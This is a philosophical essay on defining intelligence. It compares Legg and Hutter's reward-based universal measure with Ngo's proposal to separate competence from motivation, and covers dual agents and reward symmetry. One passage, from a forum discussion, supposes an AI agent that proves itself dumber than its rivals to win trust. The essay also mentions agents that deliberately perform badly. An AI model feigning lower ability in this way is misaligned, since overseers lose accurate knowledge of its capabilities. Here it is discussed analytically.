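# Should intelligence be defined apart from motivation? Legg's definition and the case for separating competence from goals

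## What is proposed, and what does it change in Legg's definition?

Intelligence is the ability, or family of abilities, that a person, an animal or a machine uses to solve problems. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and one of their disagreements is about motivation. Suppose two people know equally well how to solve a sliding-tile puzzle, and either could do it in about three minutes. One solves it, while the other finds it dull and leaves it unfinished. Someone who counts finished puzzles will score the first person higher, but someone who scores knowledge of how to solve the puzzle will rate them equally. Anyone defining intelligence has to choose between these two ways of scoring.

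Competence is knowing how to do a task well, whether or not one does it. Motivation is whatever leads a person or system to apply that competence to a given task. Performance is how well the person or system actually does the task, and it depends on both. The two puzzle-solvers have the same competence but different motivation, so their performance differs.

The best-known definition of intelligence in AI, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is about performance: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs, so they could not tie it to particular senses, surroundings or aims. They derived it from Hutter's earlier mathematical theory of an ideal learning machine.

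In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step that measures how good its situation is. The use of rewards comes from animal testing. An experimenter cannot explain a test to a rat, so they use food to steer it towards the problem. Legg and Hutter use numbers in the same way because they cannot assume that a machine understands instructions. They admit that when an animal does badly, it may have failed to solve the task or may never have found out what the task was. A third possibility is that the agent knew what would earn the reward and had no interest in earning it.

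Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, shows how goals entered the definition. It starts from the observation that people usually connect intelligence with success, which requires some objective. Many older definitions also stress learning and flexibility, which implies that the agent does not fully know its environment beforehand, so the definition refers to a wide range of environments. The goal is there to make success measurable, and neither step concerns how much the agent cares about the goal.

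### Ngo's narrower definition

Thirteen years later, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who went on to work at OpenAI, took up the definition in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo (2020) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks) might threaten humanity's future, and needed to define intelligence before discussing superintelligence. In the 2020 wording of the chapter on superintelligence, Ngo credited Legg with defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo objected that this definition mixes "the ability to understand how to perform a task" with the motivation to apply that ability so as to do well. Ngo used the word "intelligence" only for the first and left the second for a chapter on goals and agency.

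Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, restated the proposal more plainly than Ngo had. On Shah's reading, intelligence depends on whether a system "could" perform a wide range of tasks, whether or not it is motivated to. Ngo called Shah's draft a good summary and corrected other points in it, but not this one.

The change matters very little for a person who skips one puzzle but otherwise makes an effort, because Legg and Hutter's formal score adds up results over an enormous class of environments. The change matters more for a person who is indifferent to everything. On Legg and Hutter's definition, someone who knew a great deal but never acted would score no better than someone who knew nothing and never acted. On Ngo's narrower definition, the first person is highly intelligent and the second is not. The definitions roughly agree about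 someone who is eager but incompetent, since enthusiasm without competence earns little on Legg and Hutter's definition and doesn't count on Ngo's.

Ngo gave two justifications for the narrower sense. The first is that it is more in line with common usage, which is a claim about how people talk and could be false. The second is convenience, since Ngo wanted to separate the attributes "for the purposes of this report". The reason is fairly clear from the argument, which has four premises: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. If "intelligent" already meant "does well at things", the first premise would already assume part of the second, because a system cannot do well at a broad range of tasks unless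 something gets it to act. With the narrower meaning, a reader can accept the first premise and still dispute the second. This is a good reason to draw the distinction somewhere, but it does not show that the word "intelligence" has to mark it.

Ngo's phrase is also ambiguous. "The ability to understand how to perform a task" might describe a person who already knows the solution to the puzzle, or one who has never seen it but would work it out within a minute. Shah's "could" covers both. The difference matters, because a memorised solution doesn't help with the next puzzle, but it is a difference in competence and doesn't change the distinction between competence and motivation.

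### What counts as the agent

A footnote to Ngo's version of the definition discusses the word "environment". In everyday speech, a robot's environment is everything outside its body, but in Legg and Hutter's technical sense it also includes the channels through which the agent receives information and acts, such as its motors. To solve a task, the agent then only has to process incoming information and send information out.

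Ngo added "cognitive" to the paraphrase because, as Ngo explained in June 2021, someone reading Legg and Hutter's sentence naively might think a physically stronger agent is more intelligent. The added word rules that out. In a robot that lifts crates, for example, the agent is the controller, which reads the sensor signals and issues commands, while the arm is part of the environment. A stronger arm would make the crate easier to lift by making the environment easier, without changing the agent.

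In the technical sense, "cognitive tasks" include juggling, because choosing the right motor commands at the right moment is information processing. The term can mislead because most people associate it with activities like chess and algebra. The word "cognitive" excludes muscle from the agent, but physical activities still count as tasks.

Legg and Hutter's framework counts an agent's wealth as part of the environment, along with its body and the rule for handing out reward. In a forum discussion, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one commenter argues that having a billion dollars depends on the state of a particular world, whereas an agent brings only its ability to reason to every environment. The commenter is right about wealth, but an agent also brings any tendency it has to seek or ignore rewards. The framework leaves such inclinations in the agent, mixed with its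 competence, and Ngo wanted to separate them out.

### Whose words they are, and where they went

The 2020 text gets the attribution slightly wrong. The definition belongs to both Legg and Hutter, and neither of them wrote it in terms of a broad range of cognitive tasks. That wording is Ngo's, who later described it as a slight rephrasing for readers with no background in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. It is closer to H. Masum's definition, which equates intelligence with doing well at a broad range of tasks and is one of the seventy-odd definitions that Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered from other writers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a reader's guide written for a contest, repeats the error by presenting a version of the cognitive-tasks wording as Legg's definition.

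The current forum version of the report no longer contains Ngo's proposal. The chapter still opens with Legg's definition and the cognitive tasks, but Ngo replaced the sentences separating understanding from motivation with a different distinction, between agents that understand many tasks because their designers optimised them for each one and agents that can understand new tasks with little or no specific training. The old wording survives in an approving comment by Adam Shimi, who quoted it, and in *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, which reproduces both halves but labels the second "agency/autonomy", where Ngo had written only of motivation.

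Ngo published the chapter on 28 September 2020, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the new opening on 23 June 2021, so Ngo made the cut within nine months. The PDF edition differs again, crediting Legg and Hutter together and using their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. As in 2020, a "However" follows, but it now introduces the remark that there are several ways to score highly on this measure. Those ways are the specialised and general kinds of training.

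The cut removed the claim that competence is what deserves the name "intelligence", along with the appeal to common usage that supported it, but the argument is still laid out to separate competence from goals. The current text still describes agents that "understand" how to do well at tasks, using the key verb of the narrower definition. The chapter also still ends by contrasting what superintelligences will be able to do with how they will decide what to do, and it leaves the second question to the chapter on goals.

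In a later conversation with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo offered no firmer definition and called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people know its rough shape but nobody can yet describe in mechanistic detail how it works. Ngo compared it to energy, a concept that people needed to make sense of the industrial revolution but that was still imprecise when the revolution began. Ngo said that the components of general intelligence surely included memory and some kind of planning, and that one way to think about generality was as the capacity to act coherently over days, weeks or months. The 2020 report had also listed planning and coherence among the traits that characterise agency. So Ngo's own thinking separated intelligence from agency less neatly than the deleted sentences had suggested.

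### The child and the matrices

In June 2021, a commenter called Linch argued on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AGI safety from first principles* that Ngo's definition was meaningfully different from Legg and Hutter's. Linch thought people more often use Ngo's when talking about human intelligence and Legg and Hutter's when talking about machines. Linch's test case was a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices "without particular interest or inclination to do so". Raven's matrices are a widely used intelligence test in which each problem shows a pattern of simple shapes and the person taking it picks the image that best continues the pattern. The test requires very little knowledge, so testers often choose it where language or culture might distort the result.

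Linch did not say how well the child does, and the example works differently depending on the answer. In the first case, the child gets most of the problems right but doesn't care. This child has done well on a cognitive task, but it is less obvious that the child has achieved a goal, since getting the answers right was never the child's goal. The two wordings do seem to lead to different conclusions here.

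Ngo replied to this version that, in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment contains the goal, as a rule that assigns rewards. If the rule rewards correct answers and the child gives them, the child has achieved the goal in the only sense the framework recognises, whether or not the child is bored. Most people would call an environment with such a rule a task, so "doing well on tasks" is a fair translation of "achieving goals in environments". Linch had not known that the reward was part of the environment and became less sure of disagreeing. The discussion then moved to a different complaint, that Legg and Hutter look only at outcomes and not at the cognitive processes behind them.

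But suppose the child is so bored that they tick boxes at random, even though they could see the patterns if they looked. The reward rule still applies, and the child earns very little. Ngo's point about where the goal sits doesn't help here, because putting a goal into the environment defines success without giving the agent any inclination to pursue it. Both Legg and Hutter's wording and Ngo's paraphrase give this child the same low score as a classmate who tried hard but could not see the patterns. Ngo had already cut the sentences that would have distinguished the two children.

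## How does Legg and Hutter's measure work, and why does it include goals?

Legg and Hutter built their formula in small steps from their one-sentence definition. Under this formula, the bored child who ticks boxes at random gets the same score as a classmate who cannot see the patterns. One of the steps replaces "ability" with "reward received", and most of the disagreement with Ngo is about that step.

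### The loop and the Two Coins Game

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment goes first and sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent answers with an action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up and down. Then the environment sends the next perception, and so on. The record of everything so far is the history, which Legg and Hutter write as $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$

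The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. For example, $\pi(a_2 \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_2$ after that history. There are no other conditions on $\pi$. It could be a learning program, a person pressing buttons, or an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ whatever happens. The environment, $\mu$, is the same kind of rule, but it turns a history into probabilities for the next observation and reward.

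Legg and Hutter use the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round, the environment tosses two coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best rule is to guess 1 every time.

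With biased coins, the best rule can change. If each coin lands heads with probability $p$, the chance of two heads is $p^2$ and the chance of exactly one is $2p(1-p)$, so guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 once $p$ is above two thirds. At $p = 0.8$, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%. An agent that always guesses 1 now does slightly worse than one that guesses at random, which is right a third of the time whatever the bias. An agent that counts the heads, notices the bias and switches to 2 will win nearly 64% of its rounds in the long run.

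### Expected total reward

To compare agents within one environment, Legg and Hutter needed a single number for each agent. Total reward, the obvious choice, can rank agents differently depending on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

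Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by shrinking later rewards at some fixed rate, but then an agent's intelligence would depend on a rate that somebody had to pick. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then just its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

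The Two Coins Game as described breaks this limit because it can give a reward of 1 per round forever. A version with 1,000 rounds that gives 0.001 for each correct guess satisfies it. Always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5 with fair coins and 0.32 with coins that land heads 80% of the time. With the biased coins, an agent that guesses 1 for twenty rounds and then switches to 2 gets about 0.63.

Because $V$ covers the whole run, an agent can raise it by giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. In another of Legg and Hutter's toy environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down. Climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting for the same two turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*,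 objects that defining intelligence as maximising reward overvalues greedy agents, which take the largest reward they can at every stage. That may be true of a measure that scores each turn separately, but it isn't true of $V$.

### Weighting the environments

General intelligence requires doing well in many environments, not just one game. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter therefore include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward stays within the limit. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all have equal weight.

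The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter measure simplicity precisely with Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

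Each environment gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so every extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the weighted sum of the agent's values over the whole set $E$ of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it can only play chess. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be very bad at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of simple environments. Ngo's narrower definition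 would also give Deep Blue a low score, because Deep Blue lacks competence at other tasks and adding motivation would not change that.

Summing over environments also limits the effect of luck on the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will be saying yes every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions one would expect to succeed, even if they sometimes fail.

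So Legg and Hutter already accept that an agent's reward may not reflect its intelligence, and they correct for one cause of this, luck. Chen worries that a good outcome doesn't show whether the subject foresaw it. Summing over environments is a reasonable answer, because an agent that is lucky in some environments will be unlucky in others. But summing doesn't correct for indifference to reward, which lowers the score in nearly every environment where effort makes a difference.

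The first of the measure's two well-known limits is that $K$ is uncomputable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Veness estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by generating random programs in a tiny programming language, discarding those that ran for too long and testing agents on the rest.

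The other limit is that scores depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can change scores drastically. AIXI, the ideal learning machine from Hutter's earlier theory, has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, but can score close to zero on a badly chosen one. Any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can also score close to the maximum on some machine. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently stops rewarding an agent once it departs from that behaviour. Leike and Hutter regarded these machines as unnatural, but knew of no principled way to pick out the natural ones.

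The choice matters even more because a few environments dominate the sum. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), those at or below 100 determine nearly the whole score. These problems would remain even if every agent wanted reward as much as possible.

### The argument from unobservability

Legg and Hutter include goals because the concrete kind of intelligence that interests them comes into effect only when an agent actively pursues an objective. They grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, or might have no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. But they argue that its intelligence would then be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence".

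In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter discussed only the agent with no objective and said that its intelligence would have no observable consequences. The 2007 version added the separate claim about practical consequence and the agent that could act but doesn't wish to, which is the one that matters for Ngo's distinction.

Whether an ability is observable depends on how one looks for it. The bored child's answers reveal little about what the child can do, but a teacher could learn more by offering a better prize, or by noticing the child solve the same sort of pattern in a game at break. Chen gives a similar case in which a person and an AI play a puzzle game. The AI is built to get a high score, while the person may give up points to have more fun. Chen argues that if the same reward motivates individuals to different degrees, nobody can compare their intelligence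 fairly. As one remedy, Chen considers assuming that everyone taking the test pursues the reward. That would make the comparison fair, but only by holding motivation constant so that differences in score reflect competence.

A defender of Legg and Hutter can reply that $\Upsilon$ covers all computable environments, so the game at break counts too. This is a good reply, and it narrows the argument to agents whose ability never shows in their behaviour under any circumstances. But one could still look for that ability in how the agent works internally. Legg and Hutter mention R. R. Gudwin, who thought that behaviour was not enough and wanted to examine a system's architecture. They answer that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

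Ngo came to prefer defining intelligence through cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction, and told Linch so in the 2021 forum discussion of *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo thought this would be more useful for understanding AGI, even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as Legg and Hutter's definition. Ngo still wrote that starting from behaviour had been a good move when people were "much more allergic" to talking about AGI.

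The argument from unobservability is also hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's defence of their own formula. They answer the possible objection that a definition nobody can compute is impractical by comparing intelligence to randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, because the tests may miss a pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. By the same standard, a test's failure to detect an unused ability is a reason to improve the test, not to exclude the ability from the definition.

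Legg and Hutter could say that the cases differ. A hidden pattern is in the sequence whether or not anyone finds it, whereas their agent is just a rule for behaviour, $\pi$, with no unused abilities for a test to miss. This is true, but only because they chose to describe agents by their behaviour alone, so it can't also be a reason for that choice.

### Is an unused ability of no consequence?

Legg and Hutter put more weight on practical consequences, and this argument is stronger. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), their definition measures "what matters for control" because if two agents have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with the much higher score will typically win. Anyone worried about losing control to a machine has good reason to care about results. But both agents in this example are already pursuing goals, so competence largely decides who wins,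 and Ngo's definition also measures competence. The example doesn't show that an unused ability is unimportant.

Unused abilities often matter because circumstances change. A locksmith who has never broken into a house could do so if short of money, and the neighbours might reasonably consider that. Legg and Hutter's measure can include this case, because a shortage of money can be part of an environment and the locksmith's behaviour there affects the score. Their claim about consequences is therefore most plausible for an ability that its owner would not use in any environment.

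Even that ability can matter if somebody can change the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people know an AI's full algorithmic description and can copy the AI together with its memory. Two programs that never produce any output have the same $\Upsilon$, even if one contains a working method for designing proteins and the other contains nothing useful. An engineer who wanted a protein designer would have much less work to do with the first. The changed program would count as a new agent with a new score, but the old score would not have shown how close the original was to designing proteins. An unused ability has no practical consequence only if no environment brings it out and nobody can alter the agent, a much narrower case than the one Legg and Hutter describe.

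Linch raised a related objection in the discussion of *AGI safety from first principles*. If a definition scores only outcomes, greater intelligence is better for an agent by definition, at least across environments as a whole. Linch wanted to leave that as a question of fact. For example, an agent that can prove it is dumber than its rivals may win more trust and do better as a result. If such situations were common enough, a definition based on outcomes would call that agent the smarter one, which Linch found odd. Ngo liked the example and agreed that the behavioural definition might differ from people's intuitive idea of intelligent thinking.

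Legg and Hutter say that intelligence without a goal would be invisible and useless. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) gives motivation a larger role, making sufficient motivation a requirement for intelligence itself. It describes motivation as the force that sets goals and measures progress on them. According to the paper, staying alive is hard enough to require intelligence, and a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could play the same role for a program. The paper may be right about how intelligence arises, but an ability can outlast the motive for acquiring it. For example, someone who learned Latin to pass an exam may still be able to read it years later without wanting to.

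### Reward and the separate goal system

Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent its goal, and they chose rewards like those used in animal testing. If they had assumed that each agent came with a goal built in, each agent would have had only one. Rewards also work for agents that don't understand instructions. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, but a tester can reward it for winning a game or solving a puzzle, so in a broader sense the goal can be almost anything. The rule for handing out reward is part of the environment, so the tester only has to specify the environment to define the whole test.

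Legg and Hutter stipulate that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. Their definition of an agent, $\pi$, doesn't require it to seek reward, so an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ is as much an agent as AIXI.

They also admit that the environment is not quite the right place for the reward. Reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the state of the world, not a feature of the universe itself. In humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. Making reward part of the agent would also be a problem, because an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. A more accurate framework, they write, would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly.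 In their 2006 paper they had called this the "most accurate framework". They included the goal system in the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes.

Legg and Hutter make this admission while answering an objection to the limit on total reward, and they do not connect it with motivation. It is still relevant here, because a separate goal system would let one change what earns reward while keeping the agent and the world the same. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, make a similar separation but keep reward as part of the environment. They divide an environment into dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives) and a reward function, and they include all computable environments with all computable reward functions.

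Neither arrangement separates competence from the inclination to use it. In a person, pain both signals damage and creates an urge to pull away. The goal system that Legg and Hutter sketch would supply only the signal. The agent's response still depends on $\pi$, which combines what the agent has worked out with what it is inclined to do about it.

### Ability in the sentence, reward in the formula

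Ngo's complaint about mixing competence with motivation is hard to sustain against Legg and Hutter's sentence, which refers to an agent's "ability to achieve goals". In ordinary English, having an ability doesn't imply wanting to use it. A good swimmer sitting on the beach can still swim. Read this way, the sentence already describes something close to competence. Ngo's paraphrase, "the ability to do well", can be read the same way.

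The complaint is much stronger against the formula. Legg and Hutter match each phrase in the sentence to a part of the formula, and they write that the value function $V$ represents the agent's "ability to achieve". But $V$ is the reward the agent can expect given how it actually behaves, so it measures performance.

In the Two Coins Game with coins that land heads 80% of the time, imagine two players who both say "one" in every round. The first has worked out the bias but finds the game dull, while the second doesn't know about the bias. The first player is able, in the ordinary sense, to win 64% of the time, but both have a value of 0.32. If they also behave alike in every other environment, they are the same $\pi$, and therefore the same agent in this framework. Changing the weights or the reference machine could not separate them, because the difference between them is lost before scoring.

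Expected reward, $V$, is a sensible measure of ability for agents that seek reward as well as they know how. AIXI is such an agent by construction, and reinforcement-learning programs are attempts to build one. Researchers who worked mainly with such agents would understandably use $V$ to represent ability.

The rest of the 2007 paper suggests that Legg and Hutter did mean performance. They call their view of intelligence "performance orientated" and say that what matters in practice is "how well something works". In the latest restatement, Genewein and colleagues drop the word "ability" and say that the score formalises intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. They add that they do not use the score literally, only to give their informal notions of AGI and superintelligence some formal grounding. "Average performance" describes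 the formula better than the original sentence does. Ngo was therefore right about the measure, although the original sentence by itself doesn't contain the claim Ngo objected to.

Replacing $V$ with the reward that the agent would get if it tried might bring the formula into line with the sentence, but $\pi$ records only what the agent does after each history. The description of the agent would need to include something more, such as its internal workings or a list of other ways it could have behaved. Legg and Hutter left out internal workings on purpose. A list of other behaviours would need a rule for deciding which of them the agent was really capable of, since almost anyone could win the Two Coins Game by happening to say "two".

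## What score does a capable agent get if it does not want the reward?

An agent that is indifferent to reward usually gets a low score, but an agent could work against reward as skilfully as others work for it. Legg and Hutter mention such agents only in passing, when they say that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". They don't discuss what score an agent that is trying to perform badly should get.

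The exceptions can score much lower than a random agent, which scores 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the weights treat high and low rewards evenly. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI, the ideal learning machine. The twin always takes the actions it expects to bring the least reward, so it gets the lowest possible score. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, because subtracting every reward from 1 turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. The twin has to work out how its environment behaves just as AIXI does, so it is as competent as AIXI.

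### Punishments and dual agents

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study this symmetry by also letting environments punish agents with negative rewards, so that each reward is a number from -1 to 1. The paper considers only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between -1 and 1. This excludes, for example, an environment that gives rewards of +1 and -1 alternately forever, because the total never converges.

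Every agent $\pi$ then has a dual, $\bar{\pi}$, which responds to a history as $\pi$ would if every reward in it had the opposite sign:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar{s})$$

Here $s$ is a history, $\bar{s}$ is the same history with the signs of the rewards flipped, and $a$ is an action. Suppose $\pi$ tries two buttons, gets +0.1 for the red one and -0.1 for the blue one, and from then on presses red. After the same two results, its dual presses blue. The dual learns as quickly as $\pi$ but treats punishment as reward. An environment also has a dual, which behaves in the same way but flips the sign of every reward.

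Flipping the sign of every reward generally changes which action is best. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't, so an agent that already knew how the rewards worked would have no reason to change its behaviour. Alexander and Hutter note an exception for agents that can quit. A player should stay at a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but leave one that always pays between -1 and 0.

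### Why the dual's score is the exact negative

Alexander and Hutter prove that, on a suitable reference machine, the dual's score is the negative of the original agent's score. If $\pi$ scores 0.3, $\bar{\pi}$ scores -0.3.

The proof starts with one agent in one environment and replaces both with their duals. The dual environment sends the same observations with opposite rewards. The dual agent responds to those opposite rewards as $\pi$ responded to the original ones, so it takes the same actions with the same probabilities. The whole interaction is unchanged except that every reward has the opposite sign, and so does the expected total:

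$$V_{\bar{\mu}}^{\bar{\pi}} = -V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Flipping the signs twice restores the original, so the dual agent's value in an environment $\mu$ is the negative of the original agent's value in the dual environment, $\bar{\mu}$.

An agent's score is the weighted sum of these values over all environments. Every environment's dual is also in the set, so the sum for $\bar{\pi}$ contains the same values as the sum for $\pi$ with the signs reversed. But the two sums are exact negatives only if each environment has the same weight as its dual, which requires their shortest programs on the reference machine to be the same length.

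Many reference machines don't meet this condition, but Alexander and Hutter show how to modify one so that it does, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Every program on the modified machine must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. The machine runs the rest of the program normally after POS and flips the sign of the rewards after NEG. Changing the keyword turns any environment into its dual without changing the program's length. Legg and Veness had already used this trick in their practical test, where the first bit of each randomly generated program determined whether to negate the rewards. This gave randomly acting agents an average score of zero.

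Legg and Hutter's definition does not require a symmetric machine. Alexander and Hutter argue for using one because treating positive numbers as good and negative numbers as bad is only a convention. They also argue that it would be strange for an agent and its dual to have the same score unless that score was zero. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start and then acts as either $\pi$ or $\bar{\pi}$ for the whole interaction. Its score should be the average of their scores. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no meaningful difference, so its score should stay the same and must therefore be zero. The scores of $\pi$ and $\bar{\pi}$ then average to zero, so each is the negative of the other.

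By the same symmetry, an agent that ignores reward scores 0. Flipping the signs of the rewards does not change its behavior, so it is its own dual. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, which is true only of 0.

### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a player guesses before each toss. The reward is +1 for a correct guess and -1 for a wrong one. To keep the total within the limits, the rewards could be +0.001 and -0.001 over 1,000 tosses without changing the comparisons. The figures below leave out the phase in which players learn which guesses are rewarded.

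A reward-seeker says heads every time and averages $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$ per toss. Its dual says tails every time and averages -0.8. If the rewards are reversed, so that a wrong guess earns +1 and a correct one earns -1, the reward-seeker says tails and still averages +0.8, while the dual says heads and still averages -0.8.

A third player always says heads, whatever the rewards. It averages +0.8 in the original game and -0.8 in the reversed one. On a symmetric machine the two games have equal weight, so this player gets 0 overall.

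| Player | Original game | Reversed game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Its dual | -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| Always says heads | +0.8 | -0.8 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the Two Coins Game, the score doesn't depend on how well this player knows the coin. The table also shows a new problem, which is that the third player and the random guesser both get 0 even though they behave quite differently.

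The third player could even be a good learner. Suppose it watches the coin and always names the side that has come up more often. If someone swapped in a coin that favoured tails, it would eventually notice and switch. An observer could see that it understood the coin, but its average is still 0 because it never uses its rewards. Legg and Veness tested a much cruder agent called Freq, which ignores observations and usually repeats whichever action has earned the highest average reward, and it scored above zero. On a symmetric measure, then, an agent can score above zero using its rewards alone, but not if it ignores them.

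This is a reasonable measure of performance, because a player that keeps making correct guesses when they cost it money is failing at the environment's task. But the score is 0 whether the player misunderstands the rewards or just doesn't care about them.

The score of 0 is also partly an assumption. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) turns the informal argument about tossing a coin into a proof. It covers all measures that, like Legg and Hutter's, add up weighted performance across environments. Such a measure gives every dual the negative of the original agent's score if and only if it gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual. The paper says it seems reasonable to expect a score of 0 for agents that ignore reward, and uses this expectation to motivate the symmetry. Someone who thinks a knowledgeable but indifferent agent is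 intelligent would reject that expectation, and so would have less reason to want a symmetric machine.

### Taking the absolute value

Alexander and Hutter expected people to object to negative intelligence. Their main answer is that if intelligence is the ability to extract reward, an agent that extracts punishment should have a negative score. They also consider an alternative measure, $|\Upsilon(\pi)|$, which drops the minus sign on the charitable assumption that an agent with a negative score wanted to be punished. They remark that this measure fits better with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

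Their analogy is a true-false intelligence test. Someone who guesses at random on twenty questions will get about ten right. They have about a one in a million chance of getting all twenty wrong, the same as getting all twenty right. A person who gets every answer wrong therefore almost certainly knows the material and may have meant to answer that way.

The analogy works only if each question has two options. With four options per question, a random guesser has about a 1 in 315 chance of getting all twenty wrong, but less than a one in a trillion chance of getting all twenty right. Failing is much easier than succeeding, as it is in most real tasks. The symmetric measure avoids this problem because it also includes the version of the test that rewards wrong answers. An agent seeking the lowest possible score has to know the right answers to give them in that version.

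In support, Alexander and Hutter quote Plato's *Lesser Hippias*. Socrates asks Hippias, who boasts of his skill at arithmetic, about the product of three times seven hundred. Hippias could lie about it every time because he knows the answer is 2,100, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might give the right answer by accident. Socrates concludes that the person best able to tell the truth about arithmetic is also best able to lie about it, and he extends the argument to geometry and astronomy.

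Socrates goes further and concludes that the true man and the false man are the same. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, calls this proof misleading because it assumes that anyone who can deceive is false. This is a good objection to the conclusion about character, but Alexander and Hutter need only the point about ability, which still holds because lying reliably about arithmetic requires knowing arithmetic.

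They call the two measures equally valid and don't choose between them. One measures performance, and the other measures an agent's ability to push its rewards consistently to an extreme in either direction. They also acknowledge that measuring intelligence by average performance might conflict with some everyday uses of the word "intelligent". The concession is notable because Hutter helped write the original definition.

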